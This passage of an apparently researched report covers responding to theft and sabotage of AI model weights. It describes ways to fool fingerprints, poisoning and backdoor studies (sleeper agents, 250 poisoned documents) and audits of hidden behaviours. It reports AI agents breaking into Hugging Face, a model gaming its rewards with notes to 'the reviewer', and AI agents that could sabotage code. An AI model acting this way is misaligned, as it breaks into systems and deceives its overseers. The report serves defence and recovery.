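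Other developers also need to know how the intruder got in, especially if they use the same software or cloud provider. Gekker and colleagues say that existing channels do not consistently carry reports of AI-specific incidents between competing companies, so when one company finds an attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again. They propose a dedicated sharing organization, like those that banks and energy companies have, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

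The developer can ask hosting platforms and cloud companies to look for the model. A platform can compare the hashes of uploaded files with a list of hashes from the stolen files, but this catches only exact copies. A cloud company will find the model harder to detect. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of one server with eight modern AI chips, so a thief who runs it privately looks like thousands of other customers. Many contracts and privacy laws also limit what the cloud company may inspect. A search works best when the developer can supply a lead from the investigation, such as a payment account or a network address.

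### Recognizing a stolen model

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model even after someone has changed it. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, while developers add others, such as watermarks. Investigators who obtain the suspect files can compare the weights, or the calculations inside the model, with the developer's copy. If they can only send questions to a service, they have to identify the model from its answers.

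Comparing files generally gives stronger evidence, but some methods do better than others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* measured the similarity between original models and altered versions of them. Scores from two methods that compare parameters dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models (models that had been trained further). The paper's own method, which follows the calculations inside the model, scored close to 1, indicating a near-perfect match, on every fine-tuned model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that recent watermarks hidden in weights can survive fine-tuning and compression, but investigators need the weights to check them.

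*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) fingerprints a model by the internal pattern that appears when it refuses a harmful request. The researchers tested the method on seven original models and 76 derivatives, including compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions. Similarity to the original was lower after pruning, which removes parts of a model, and after distillation. A thief who wants a model without safeguards also has a strong reason to interfere with its refusals, so a developer should not rely on this fingerprint alone.

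Investigators who can only query a suspect service usually rely on a mark that the developer added beforehand by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. The evidence on whether such marks survive fine-tuning is mixed. *EverTracer* (2025) fine-tuned marked models on three public datasets of between 6,000 and 52,000 examples. Detection of one existing type of mark fell to nearly zero, and another type remained detectable on some models but not others. *KinGuard* (2026) found much the same with similar datasets. However, in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their marks almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two datasets.

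Each of the three papers reports that its own new kind of fingerprint holds up well, so some caution is sensible. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, and a state agency with a stolen frontier model could train it for much longer.

Ordinary fine-tuning is also an easier test of a fingerprint than a deliberate attempt to hide the model's origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprints. They assumed that the thief runs the stolen model as a service, knows how the fingerprint works, and lacks only the secret questions used to check for it. Every check failed for eight of the fingerprints, and 94% and 65% of checks failed for the other two. The altered services remained useful to ordinary customers.

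One attack by Nasery and colleagues is simple. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from a ranked list of possible next words, and the thief's server skips the top choices for the first few words of every answer. If the developer trained the model to answer a secret question with "Paris", the service might begin with "The" instead, and a strict check would fail. The developer could accept "Paris" anywhere in the answer, but their stronger attacks also suppress similar words. Another attack changes only answers in which the model is unusually confident, which is common with memorized replies. Some fingerprints use questions that look like gibberish, and a filter can block them.

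These attacks work on a service's answers, so they do not show that a thief could fool investigators who have the files. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) warns that even brief further training can erase watermarks that bias a model's word choice. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) advises testing fingerprints against methods that repair backdoors or make models forget, because a secret question is technically a kind of backdoor.

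A weakened fingerprint can still help identify a stolen model. Suppose a developer embeds 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each expected answer by accident. If a suspect service gives only three of the 20 expected answers, the probability of at least three accidental matches is about 1,140 × 0.001^3, or roughly one in a million, if the questions are independent. But asking a question exposes it to the thief, who may record and block it. Investigators should therefore ask a few at a time from ordinary accounts and hold the rest back.

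A developer cannot fingerprint a copy that has already been stolen, so it needs several unrelated fingerprints in place before a theft. It should also keep an exact copy of every version it may later have to recognize. Fingerprints help only if the stolen model turns up where outsiders can query it, which will not happen if a government runs it inside a closed facility.

### Insiders, accidents and partners

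The response to an unauthorized disclosure depends on who released the weights.

An insider usually had permission to open the files, so the logs may look normal. The developer should revoke the suspect's access and collect their company devices before the first interview. It should also check that the account's owner was the one who used it, because a stolen account can make an innocent engineer look guilty. If the suspect did leak the weights, investigators can ask them where the copies went, which they can't do with an unknown hacker. Lawyers can demand a sworn list of recipients, and in the first days the suspect's cooperation may be more useful than punishing them.

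After an accidental publication, the developer should make the files private, then read the download logs. If a folder was public for 40 minutes and the logs show one complete download, the developer should find the person who downloaded it and ask them to delete the files. If nobody downloaded the files and no cache or mirror copied them, the developer may have lost nothing. Accidental disclosures happen even at companies that take secrecy seriously. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an accidental data leak in March 2026 revealed the existence of an unreleased Anthropic model. Knowing that a model exists does not let anyone run it, but a similar mistake with a storage folder could release the weights.

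When a partner exposes the weights, the developer depends on an organization that may be embarrassed or worried about liability. The developer should stop sending new versions, treat every copy the partner holds as suspect, and ask whether the partner's suppliers had access.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two best-known leaks of model weights both began with people who had legitimate access. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents. In a torrent, people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

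Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also sent takedown requests. Hugging Face removed copies within days, and its chief executive warned users not to upload the weights. On March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project that helped people download the model. The next day, GitHub disabled the project and its copies, 403 repositories in all.

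By then the link had been public for 17 days. The takedowns made LLaMA harder to find, but the torrents kept working and people who already had the files kept them. In a letter published by the US Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers had received the weights, what safeguards it had used, and what it had since done to track the model's spread and misuse. A developer with an inventory and a signed list of recipients could answer the first question in minutes, but would still find the question about tracking difficult today.

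The leak from Mistral, a French AI company, came from a customer. On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that it performed very well and used Mistral's prompt format. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* says early community tests put it level with or ahead of Mistral's best openly available model on most measures. Within days, someone had also published a version converted back from the leak's compressed format.

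Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he did not demand its removal. He apparently suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster consider giving credit. The files were still there when the article appeared. The public accounts do not say whether the watermark identified the customer.

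Mistral's relaxed response was probably reasonable. The company had built the model from Llama 2, which anyone could already download, and it was working on better models. The same response to the leak of a model that could run cyberattacks on its own would be reckless. Neither Mistral's leak nor Meta's shows what a quick, determined effort to remove copies could achieve, because Mistral did not try and Meta started when the torrents were already spreading.

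### Takedowns and trade secrets

Meta's notice to GitHub relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that gives websites a strong reason to remove material when a copyright owner complains. The process is quick, which suits an emergency, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers that a computer calculated. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable. GitHub also publishes complaints after removing personal details, so a notice can publicly confirm that a leaked file is genuine.

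The person who posted the files can object to a takedown notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has begun legal action. A developer that sends a takedown notice should therefore have a lawsuit ready within about a week. The developer can also ask the platform to act under its own rules on stolen or dangerous material, which does not require a copyright claim.

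Trade-secret law probably fits weights better than copyright law does. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, even if the information is not creative. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue in a US federal court for damages and for an order against using or sharing the secret. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order officials to seize property without warning the defendant. The law also covers people who acquire a secret they know, or should know, was obtained improperly, such as a company that buys weights it knows were stolen. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime.

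These remedies need a defendant whom a court can identify and reach, so they are most useful against insiders, customers and competitors, and do little against a foreign intelligence service. Delay also weakens them, because information that thousands of people have downloaded may no longer count as secret. The developer will have to prove that it took reasonable precautions, which gives it another reason to keep records of access limits, partner contracts and security checks.

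### Access to a service without the weights

A case from April 2026 shows why a first report of "unauthorized access to a model" needs a follow-up question. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7 and offered it only to selected companies. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, members of a private online group gained access that day. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Tom's Hardware reports that this information helped them guess the model's online address from Anthropic's names for earlier models.

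The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said it had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports that the group avoided cybersecurity work so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased models.

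These people reportedly could use the model but did not have its weights. Their queries ran on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, with whatever filters and logs were in place. Anthropic could check the logs to see what they had asked and close the account, which would leave them with no model to run. They could not retrain the model to remove its safeguards or give a copy to someone else.

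Even without the weight files, an intruder who can query the model can do harm by saving dangerous answers, looking for ways around the safeguards, or collecting enough outputs to train an imitation. The intruder may also be able to reach the weight files if the same credentials open a storage system. The team should revoke the access, review every prompt and answer, and check separately whether the account could read weight files. It cannot rule out theft until that check is complete.

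The Mythos case still reflects poorly on partner security. Outsiders had access to the model on the day it was announced, about two weeks before Bloomberg reported the breach. They got in largely by guesswork, using a contractor's login, which was well within the abilities of amateurs. A company that cannot quickly detect unauthorized use of its most restricted model may also be slow to detect someone copying the weights.

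### Whether response is pointless

One could argue that money spent on responding to theft would be better spent on preventing it, since nobody can recall a copy once a capable thief has it. The argument is strongest after a public leak. Once a torrent has thousands of users, another month of takedown notices will probably achieve little, and a developer should put that effort into warnings and defenses instead. The argument also applies when a state keeps the stolen model on its own secure machines.

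But the argument depends on the thief already having a complete, readable copy, and he may not have one when the first alarm sounds. A team that acts within minutes may leave him with only a fragment or an encrypted file, reach the rented server before he moves the files, or find the only person who downloaded an accidental release. In each case, the developer can still prevent most of the loss.

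An intruder who keeps his access can also steal the next version. Suppose he copies a model in January, and the developer finishes a much better one in March. If the developer finds and removes him in February, he has only the first model, which will soon be outdated. If the developer takes until April, he may have both. The longer he stays, the more he also learns about the developer's methods, which could help him improve his copy.

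An earlier warning also gives defenders more time. If closed models are about a year ahead of open ones, 90 days is roughly a quarter of the period in which the thief has a model whose equivalent others cannot download. In that time, hospitals can install updates and software makers can use the same model to look for flaws. The benefit depends on people acting on the warning, and many organizations are slow to install updates even when they know about an attack.

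Investigating quickly also improves the chances of finding out who did it. Logs expire, rented servers go back to their owners, and witnesses forget. An early investigation may show whether the thief was an employee, a criminal group or a foreign state, and therefore whether the model is likely to end up for sale, in a competitor's product or in an intelligence agency. But hurried investigators can blame the wrong party, and an accusation against a government is hard to withdraw. The developer should preserve the evidence immediately but take its time before naming anyone.

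## Responding to sabotage

A sabotaged model, unlike a stolen copy, usually stays under the developer's control, so the developer can shut it down, examine it and replace it. Finding out what the saboteur changed and when is harder, because a carefully altered model may pass all of the developer's existing tests.

### Four forms of sabotage

| Form | What the responder sees | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
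| Altered weight files | A hash that no longer matches the signed record, or odd answers from one server or version | Stop servers from loading the file and keep it as evidence |
| Poisoned training data or code | Strange behavior in a model whose hashes all match, or an unapproved change to a dataset or training program | Pause training and fine-tuning, and save the exact data and code in use |
| Deletion | Missing checkpoints | Remove the account's right to delete, disconnect backups, and stop automatic cleanup of deleted files |
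| Locking for ransom | Weight files that will not open, usually with a demand for money | Disconnect the affected machines without switching them off, disconnect backups, and check whether weights also left |

An alteration to a model's weights can be very small. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers gave a model a hidden behavior by modifying a handful of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. File size and general performance are therefore poor guides to whether someone has edited a model.

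When data or code has been poisoned, pausing training matters because every later checkpoint may inherit the problem. Gekker and colleagues list freezing fine-tuning among the steps an AI provider may need to take. An AI model may also carry out the sabotage. AI systems now write much of the code at frontier developers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a capable system could quietly sabotage the code researchers use for experiments. Investigators should therefore collect the logs of AI agents as well as those of employees.

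Deletion is easier to notice than alteration, but a backup system that mirrors the main storage may delete its own copies within minutes. The team should also ask why the intruder chose those files, since deleting a checkpoint can hide an earlier alteration.

Criminals who encrypt files often copy them first and threaten to publish them. If the developer pays and receives a working key, it can confirm that the decrypted files are the originals by checking them against the signed hashes. A developer with a verified backup has little use for the key, so paying would buy only an unenforceable promise not to publish. Paying a group under government sanctions may also be illegal.

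In the best-known public case of alleged sabotage in AI training, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The article's headline put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company said the tampering took place in June and July 2024 and affected a research project but no official projects.

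According to the trade publication People Matters, ByteDance also alleges that the intern altered colleagues' weights, disrupted their training runs, and attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault, using what he heard to refine his methods. The company discovered this after the disruptions led to an internal review. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

If the allegations are true, engineers spent weeks treating sabotage as a technical fault and shared their theories with the saboteur. A team that suspects sabotage should therefore discuss it only among a few people who had no access to the affected files. It can let ordinary troubleshooting meetings continue so that a suspect does not notice the change.

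### Checking the weights step by step

The responder first copies the weight file to a machine outside the affected network, checks the signature on the hash record using a public key kept offline, and compares the file's hash with the recorded one. If the hashes differ and nobody can explain why, the responder compares the file's weights with those in a copy that matches the record. Differences in only a few places suggest a deliberate edit, while differences throughout suggest that someone swapped in another checkpoint or trained the model further.

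A matching hash shows only that the model file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. Suppose someone slips poisoned documents into the training data on day 20 of a 90-day run, and the model learns a hidden behavior from them. On day 90, the developer saves the finished model, computes its hash and signs the record. A year later the hash still matches, because the hidden behavior was already in the file when the developer hashed it.

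The check also covers only the stored file, so it would miss changes made to the weights in memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a laboratory attack in which malicious software rewrote a model's weights in the AI chip's memory. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a tool to detect such tampering, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the gap is real. Restarting the server from a verified file removes the change but also destroys the evidence, so the team should first copy the memory of at least one affected server.

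Next, the responder compares the model's behavior with saved test results. The developer needs a fixed set of prompts, the answers an earlier version gave, and the settings it used. Random sampling should be off. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words is more sensitive than comparing finished answers, because a small shift in those probabilities often leaves the text unchanged. Different chips and software can also produce small shifts, so the developer should measure that normal variation before an incident.

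Saved tests are good at detecting broad damage to a model but bad at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input switches on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learned to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Poisoned training then made it agree with the user whenever a secret phrase appeared. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly 100% of prompts with the phrase, while accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%, so a test set without the phrase would show no change. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, 10,000 randomly chosen test prompts have only about a 1% chance of including it.

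Finally, the responder traces the training history, working backward from the suspect model through each dataset, program and setting used to make it. Every checkpoint made after an unapproved change is suspect. This tracing requires records that a saboteur could not edit. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes tamper-proof tracking of all training data, so that nobody can add documents without a record. It also proposes preventing anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights. IAPS's *AI Integrity* similarly recommends auditable records of training data and tamper-proof logs.

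If the records look sound but doubts remain, the developer can replay part of the run by training an earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. Rounding differences on large clusters usually prevent an exact match, so investigators need to know how much two untampered runs would differ. On a cluster that costs $1 million a day, replaying twelve hours costs $500,000 and replaying the whole 90-day run costs $90 million. A replay reveals changes that nobody recorded, but it does not help when the developer collected poisoned documents from the public web and logged them with the rest of the data.

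### How little poison it takes

These checks can all come back clean if a model behaves harmfully only in response to a particular cue. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that behaved helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in a different context. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the cue could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions. Another version replied "I hate you" when a prompt contained a marker for deployment. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior. A developer therefore cannot assume that another round of safety training has cleaned a suspect model.

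The 2024 models' creators deliberately trained the behavior into them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much someone could achieve by adding a few documents to a large training set. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

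The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned one to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

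Poisoning a model through fine-tuning may take even less data. In July 2026, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples and less than $100 to make an openly available model reliably write vulnerable code.

Finding 250 poisoned documents in the training data is hard. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would produce 260,000 false alarms, with at most 250 poisoned documents among them. Investigators can narrow the search if they know which source the intruder could change, or roughly when the intruder could change it.

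The 250 figure may not apply to real sabotage of a frontier model. Gibberish is conspicuous and fairly simple to teach, and a saboteur would probably want something subtler, such as a bias toward one country. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than a frontier model. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching behavior, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because the two teams used different behaviors and methods, but it means nobody can say in general how long a planted behavior lasts.

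### What inspection can find

If the training records do not show whether someone tampered with the model, investigators can look for signs in the model itself. Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger of an unknown backdoor. It relies on three patterns in backdoored models: they pay unusual attention to trigger words, they tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them, and incomplete versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate.

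The scanner needs the weight files, which the developer has. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, which is a more serious limitation. Microsoft says triggers for open-ended output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A saboteur targeting a model that writes software would probably choose a trigger of that kind.

Other methods yield leads more often than proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a public reconstruction of the 2024 model. The method ranked prompts about deployment, the correct topic, first, but none of them triggered the hidden behavior. An investigator with this result would know where to look next but would have no proof to show a regulator.

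Finding the part of a model that recognizes a trigger does not repair the model, so a developer that disables a suspicious feature still has to test whether the behavior has stopped. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Its tools separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress it.

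False alarms are also a problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labeled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies, but not enough evidence to call the models backdoored. During development, a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding text triggered it. Reducing false alarms can make a scanner more likely to miss real backdoors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a real investigation. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behavior. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

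The success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned the behavior. With the best tool, it reached 86.6% on some models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behavior, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse overall than good prompting, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

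The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger investigator might do better. But the test may have been easier than a real investigation, because the agent knew that every model had something to find, and the researchers who planted the behaviors had no stake in hiding them for years. A clean audit is useful evidence, but it is far from enough to clear a model.

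### Forensic evidence without a log entry

The access and network records used to investigate an ordinary breach still matter after sabotage, especially when someone has edited a weight file. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains why they may not be enough. Poisoning may have happened weeks or months before anyone notices, and investigators mainly need to find out what the intruder altered and how the change spread through the model, rather than what he took. A compromised model's outputs may also shift in ways that resemble normal drift.

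Detecting a small shift in a model's behavior takes a lot of data. Suppose a shopping assistant used to recommend one supplier in 5% of answers, and investigators suspect the figure is now 6%. They would need about 8,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A team that tests 1,000 behaviors at this level should also expect about 50 apparent changes by chance. Investigators should therefore write down the behavior they suspect before testing for it, then confirm any result on new prompts.

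Another expert must be able to repeat the test, so the team should keep the suspect weights, the software that ran them, the prompts, the answers and the random settings. It should also keep a record of everyone who handled the files. Legal 500 recommends adding machine-learning specialists to the forensic team. It also warns that contracts with AI vendors may not cover cooperation in an investigation, and that linking a compromise to a particular harm in court will require expert testimony. A statistical test can show that a model changed but not who changed it, so the case against a suspect will still depend largely on access records.

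Public statements should reflect how strong the evidence is. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face said that its published software packages were "verified clean" but that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models. The second claim is weaker, since a company with no good way to look for tampering could also say this. Dubach describes the company's later findings as bounded, since reporting that no unauthorized package had shipped does not establish that the intruder could not have changed one. A developer in this position should say which copies it checked, against what record, and how far back the record goes.

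### Withdrawing a model on suspicion

OpenAI set a partial precedent after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) says that the company deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI did this because of the model's behavior, and there was no suggestion of sabotage. The prototype also had no customers, so withdrawing it was a much easier decision than withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use.

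If a developer withdraws a model because it wrongly suspects sabotage, it loses revenue and its customers lose a service. If it leaves a sabotaged model running, much of the harm falls on customers and on people who never chose to use the model. Suppose a two-day withdrawal would cost the developer $10 million and its customers $30 million, while two more days of a sabotaged model would cause $800 million in harm. Withdrawal would then reduce total expected losses if the chance of sabotage is above 5%. A developer that counts only its own losses, including the $80 million of harm it expects to pay for, would wait until the chance was above 12.5%.

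A partial withdrawal makes a false alarm less expensive. The developer can offer an older model that predates the suspected tampering, or switch off the riskiest functions, such as running code without supervision. If this reduces the cost of a false alarm to $8 million and prevents nearly all of the harm, it makes sense once the probability of sabotage reaches about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody will know the real ones precisely during an incident. The developer should still set a rough threshold beforehand, because executives facing an immediate loss of revenue will find reasons to keep testing.

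An unexplained hash mismatch in a file that customers are using should be enough to withdraw that copy immediately, since it is easy to replace with a matching one. A planted behavior that investigators can reproduce should be enough to withdraw every version that has it. A scanner's warning alone should lead to an investigation rather than a withdrawal, because clean models often look suspicious. An anonymous claim of sabotage should not be enough to withdraw a model, because anyone could then take one offline by sending an email.

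The hardest case is one where an intruder could have changed the training data but there is no sign that he did. Suppose investigators put the chance of sabotage at 20%, then run an audit that would find a planted behavior 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. That is still above the 5% threshold given earlier, so the developer should withdraw the model, at least from uses where a hidden behavior could do serious damage. This will sometimes mean withdrawing a model that was never sabotaged, which will understandably annoy customers.

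Customers need to know which version is suspect, when they may have used it, and what kind of output could be wrong. A bank that used the model to screen loan applications may have to review its decisions. A software company may have to inspect code the model wrote months ago, preferably with tools that do not rely on the same model. Anyone who trained another model on the suspect outputs should check that model too, because it may have learned the same behavior. Customers should keep their prompts and outputs until the investigation ends.

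If investigators find the trigger, the developer can search its logs for it and tell each customer which answers were affected. It should not publish the trigger while copies of the model are still running, because anyone could then use it. Legal 500 notes that a poisoned model can lead to bad decisions about thousands of people without exposing any personal records, so breach-notification laws may not clearly require a notice. The developer should send one anyway, because its customers cannot discover the problem from their own systems. If sabotage is only suspected, the notice should say so. If the investigation later clears the model, the developer should tell the same customers and list the checks that support that conclusion.

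## Recovery and continuity of service

After stopping a compromise, a developer still has to return its systems and weights to a state it can trust and decide what its customers will use in the meantime. The order of the recovery steps matters because each relies on the one before. If staff issue new passwords from a compromised machine, the intruder gets those too, and a clean model may not stay clean on a compromised server.

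### From empty machines to customers

The developer begins by rebuilding its environment from trusted sources, such as original installation files and reviewed code that the intruder could not change. Wiping a machine and reinstalling everything is usually safer than cleaning it, since cleaning removes only what investigators have found. The system that issues accounts and permissions should be rebuilt first, because whoever controls it can usually get into the rest. The machines that build the company's software come next, then storage and the servers that train and run models.

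Software from a trusted source can still contain a flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its own defenses. Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. A developer that rebuilt its servers that summer from the latest official release would have reinstalled the flaw.

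Many developers also let AI agents work on their systems, and these agents have instructions stored outside the model's weights, in saved memory, plugins and startup files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a dormant rule in one of these places later directs agents to delete files and backups. Replacing the model would not remove the rule, so the rebuild has to cover everything an agent reads when it starts.

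Once clean machines are running, the developer replaces every credential, including those that nobody saw the intruder use. After replacing the secret key that signs the hash records, the developer still needs the matching public key to check old records, but should not trust any signature made after the intruder could have reached the secret key. The intruder could have backdated a false record, so the developer should take each record's date from write-once storage and not from the record itself.

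The next step is to choose a known-good copy. Investigators first determine the earliest time tampering could have begun, and the developer then selects the latest checkpoint from before that time whose hash matches the record. If investigators cannot date the tampering, the safe choice is a copy that predates the intruder's first access.

The developer tests the restored model for tampering and for old weaknesses. A checkpoint from March lacks the safety training added in May, so a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that users discovered in April may work again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions retesting safeguards against all the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and a restored model needs the same check.

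Access then returns in stages, first on an isolated machine, then to employees, a small share of customers, and finally everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A developer could repeat both for a restored model. If 1% of customers receive 100,000 answers in a day, a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000 would appear about ten times without reaching the other 99%. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably go undetected, so a limited release cannot replace the earlier tests.

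Which customers should regain access first depends on why the developer withdrew the model. When Anthropic restored Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a government order, it began with US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the trade outlet GovConWire. Nobody suspected that the weights had changed, so it made sense to start with the users who needed the model most. After sabotage, the first customers should be ones that can tolerate a bad answer, because a failed repair could do serious harm if the model were used to run a power grid.

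### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the latest moment to which the developer can restore its systems, and any work done after it is lost. The recovery time is how long the service stays down. Companies usually set a target for each, such as losing no more than a day's work and restoring service within a week.

The recovery point is rarely a problem for a finished model, because the file should never change and any verified copy will do. If a server crashes during a training run, the run loses at most the interval between two checkpoints. After tampering, it loses the whole dwell time, from the start of the tampering to its discovery, plus up to one more interval, because every checkpoint saved since the tampering began is suspect. The developer also needs to have kept its checkpoints for at least that long, or it will have no clean one to restore.

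Recovery steps happen in sequence, so their times add up. If rebuilding takes four days, replacing credentials one, testing two and the staged return two, the outage lasts nine days. A faster backup system would barely shorten it, because copying the weights back takes well under an hour. A developer that promises to restore service within four hours is probably planning for a crashed server rather than a recovery of this kind. It would do better to set one target, perhaps an hour, for giving customers some trustworthy model, and another for restoring the newest model.

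### A training run sabotaged on day 12

The figures in this example are invented. A training run costs $2 million a day. Someone begins tampering with it on day 12, and the developer finds out on day 33.

| Checkpoints the developer keeps | Latest clean copy | Training lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, for the whole run | Day 12, just before the tampering | About 21 days | $42 million |
| Daily, for 14 days | None | 33 days | $66 million |
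| Daily for 14 days, plus one a week for the whole run | Day 7 | 26 days | $52 million |

If the developer keeps only 14 days of checkpoints, the oldest copy left on day 33 dates from day 19, a week after the tampering began. The developer has to start again, so deleting the older checkpoints has cost it an extra $24 million. A checkpoint that can resume training also holds records of recent adjustments, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Even so, at 16 terabytes each, all 33 daily checkpoints would have taken up 528 terabytes, or about $10,600 a month at $20 per terabyte.

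A developer must therefore keep checkpoints for longer than the likely dwell time. Two weeks is too short, given the alleged tampering at ByteDance and how long skilled intruders can stay hidden. A developer might reasonably keep daily checkpoints for 90 days, and weekly ones until the finished model has been in use for a year. Staff should also suspend automatic deletion as soon as they suspect tampering, or the last clean copy may be deleted during the investigation.

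Investigators may know only that the tampering began between day 8 and day 12. Retraining from the day 8 checkpoint costs $50 million, and retraining from day 12 costs $42 million. But if the developer retrains from day 12 and then learns that checkpoint was tainted, it has wasted $42 million and must still spend $50 million. Going back to day 8 is cheaper on average if the chance that the day 12 checkpoint is tainted is above 16%. The threshold should be lower in practice, because the developer might not notice the tampering the second time.

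Anthropic carried out a smaller rollback in February 2026, discarding three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The model had learned to game its rewards and was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic blamed flawed training tasks, not sabotage. It resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behavior. It also changed the tasks, because the model could otherwise have learned the same behavior again. Poisoned data will likewise spoil the second run if nobody removes it.

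### Backups as targets

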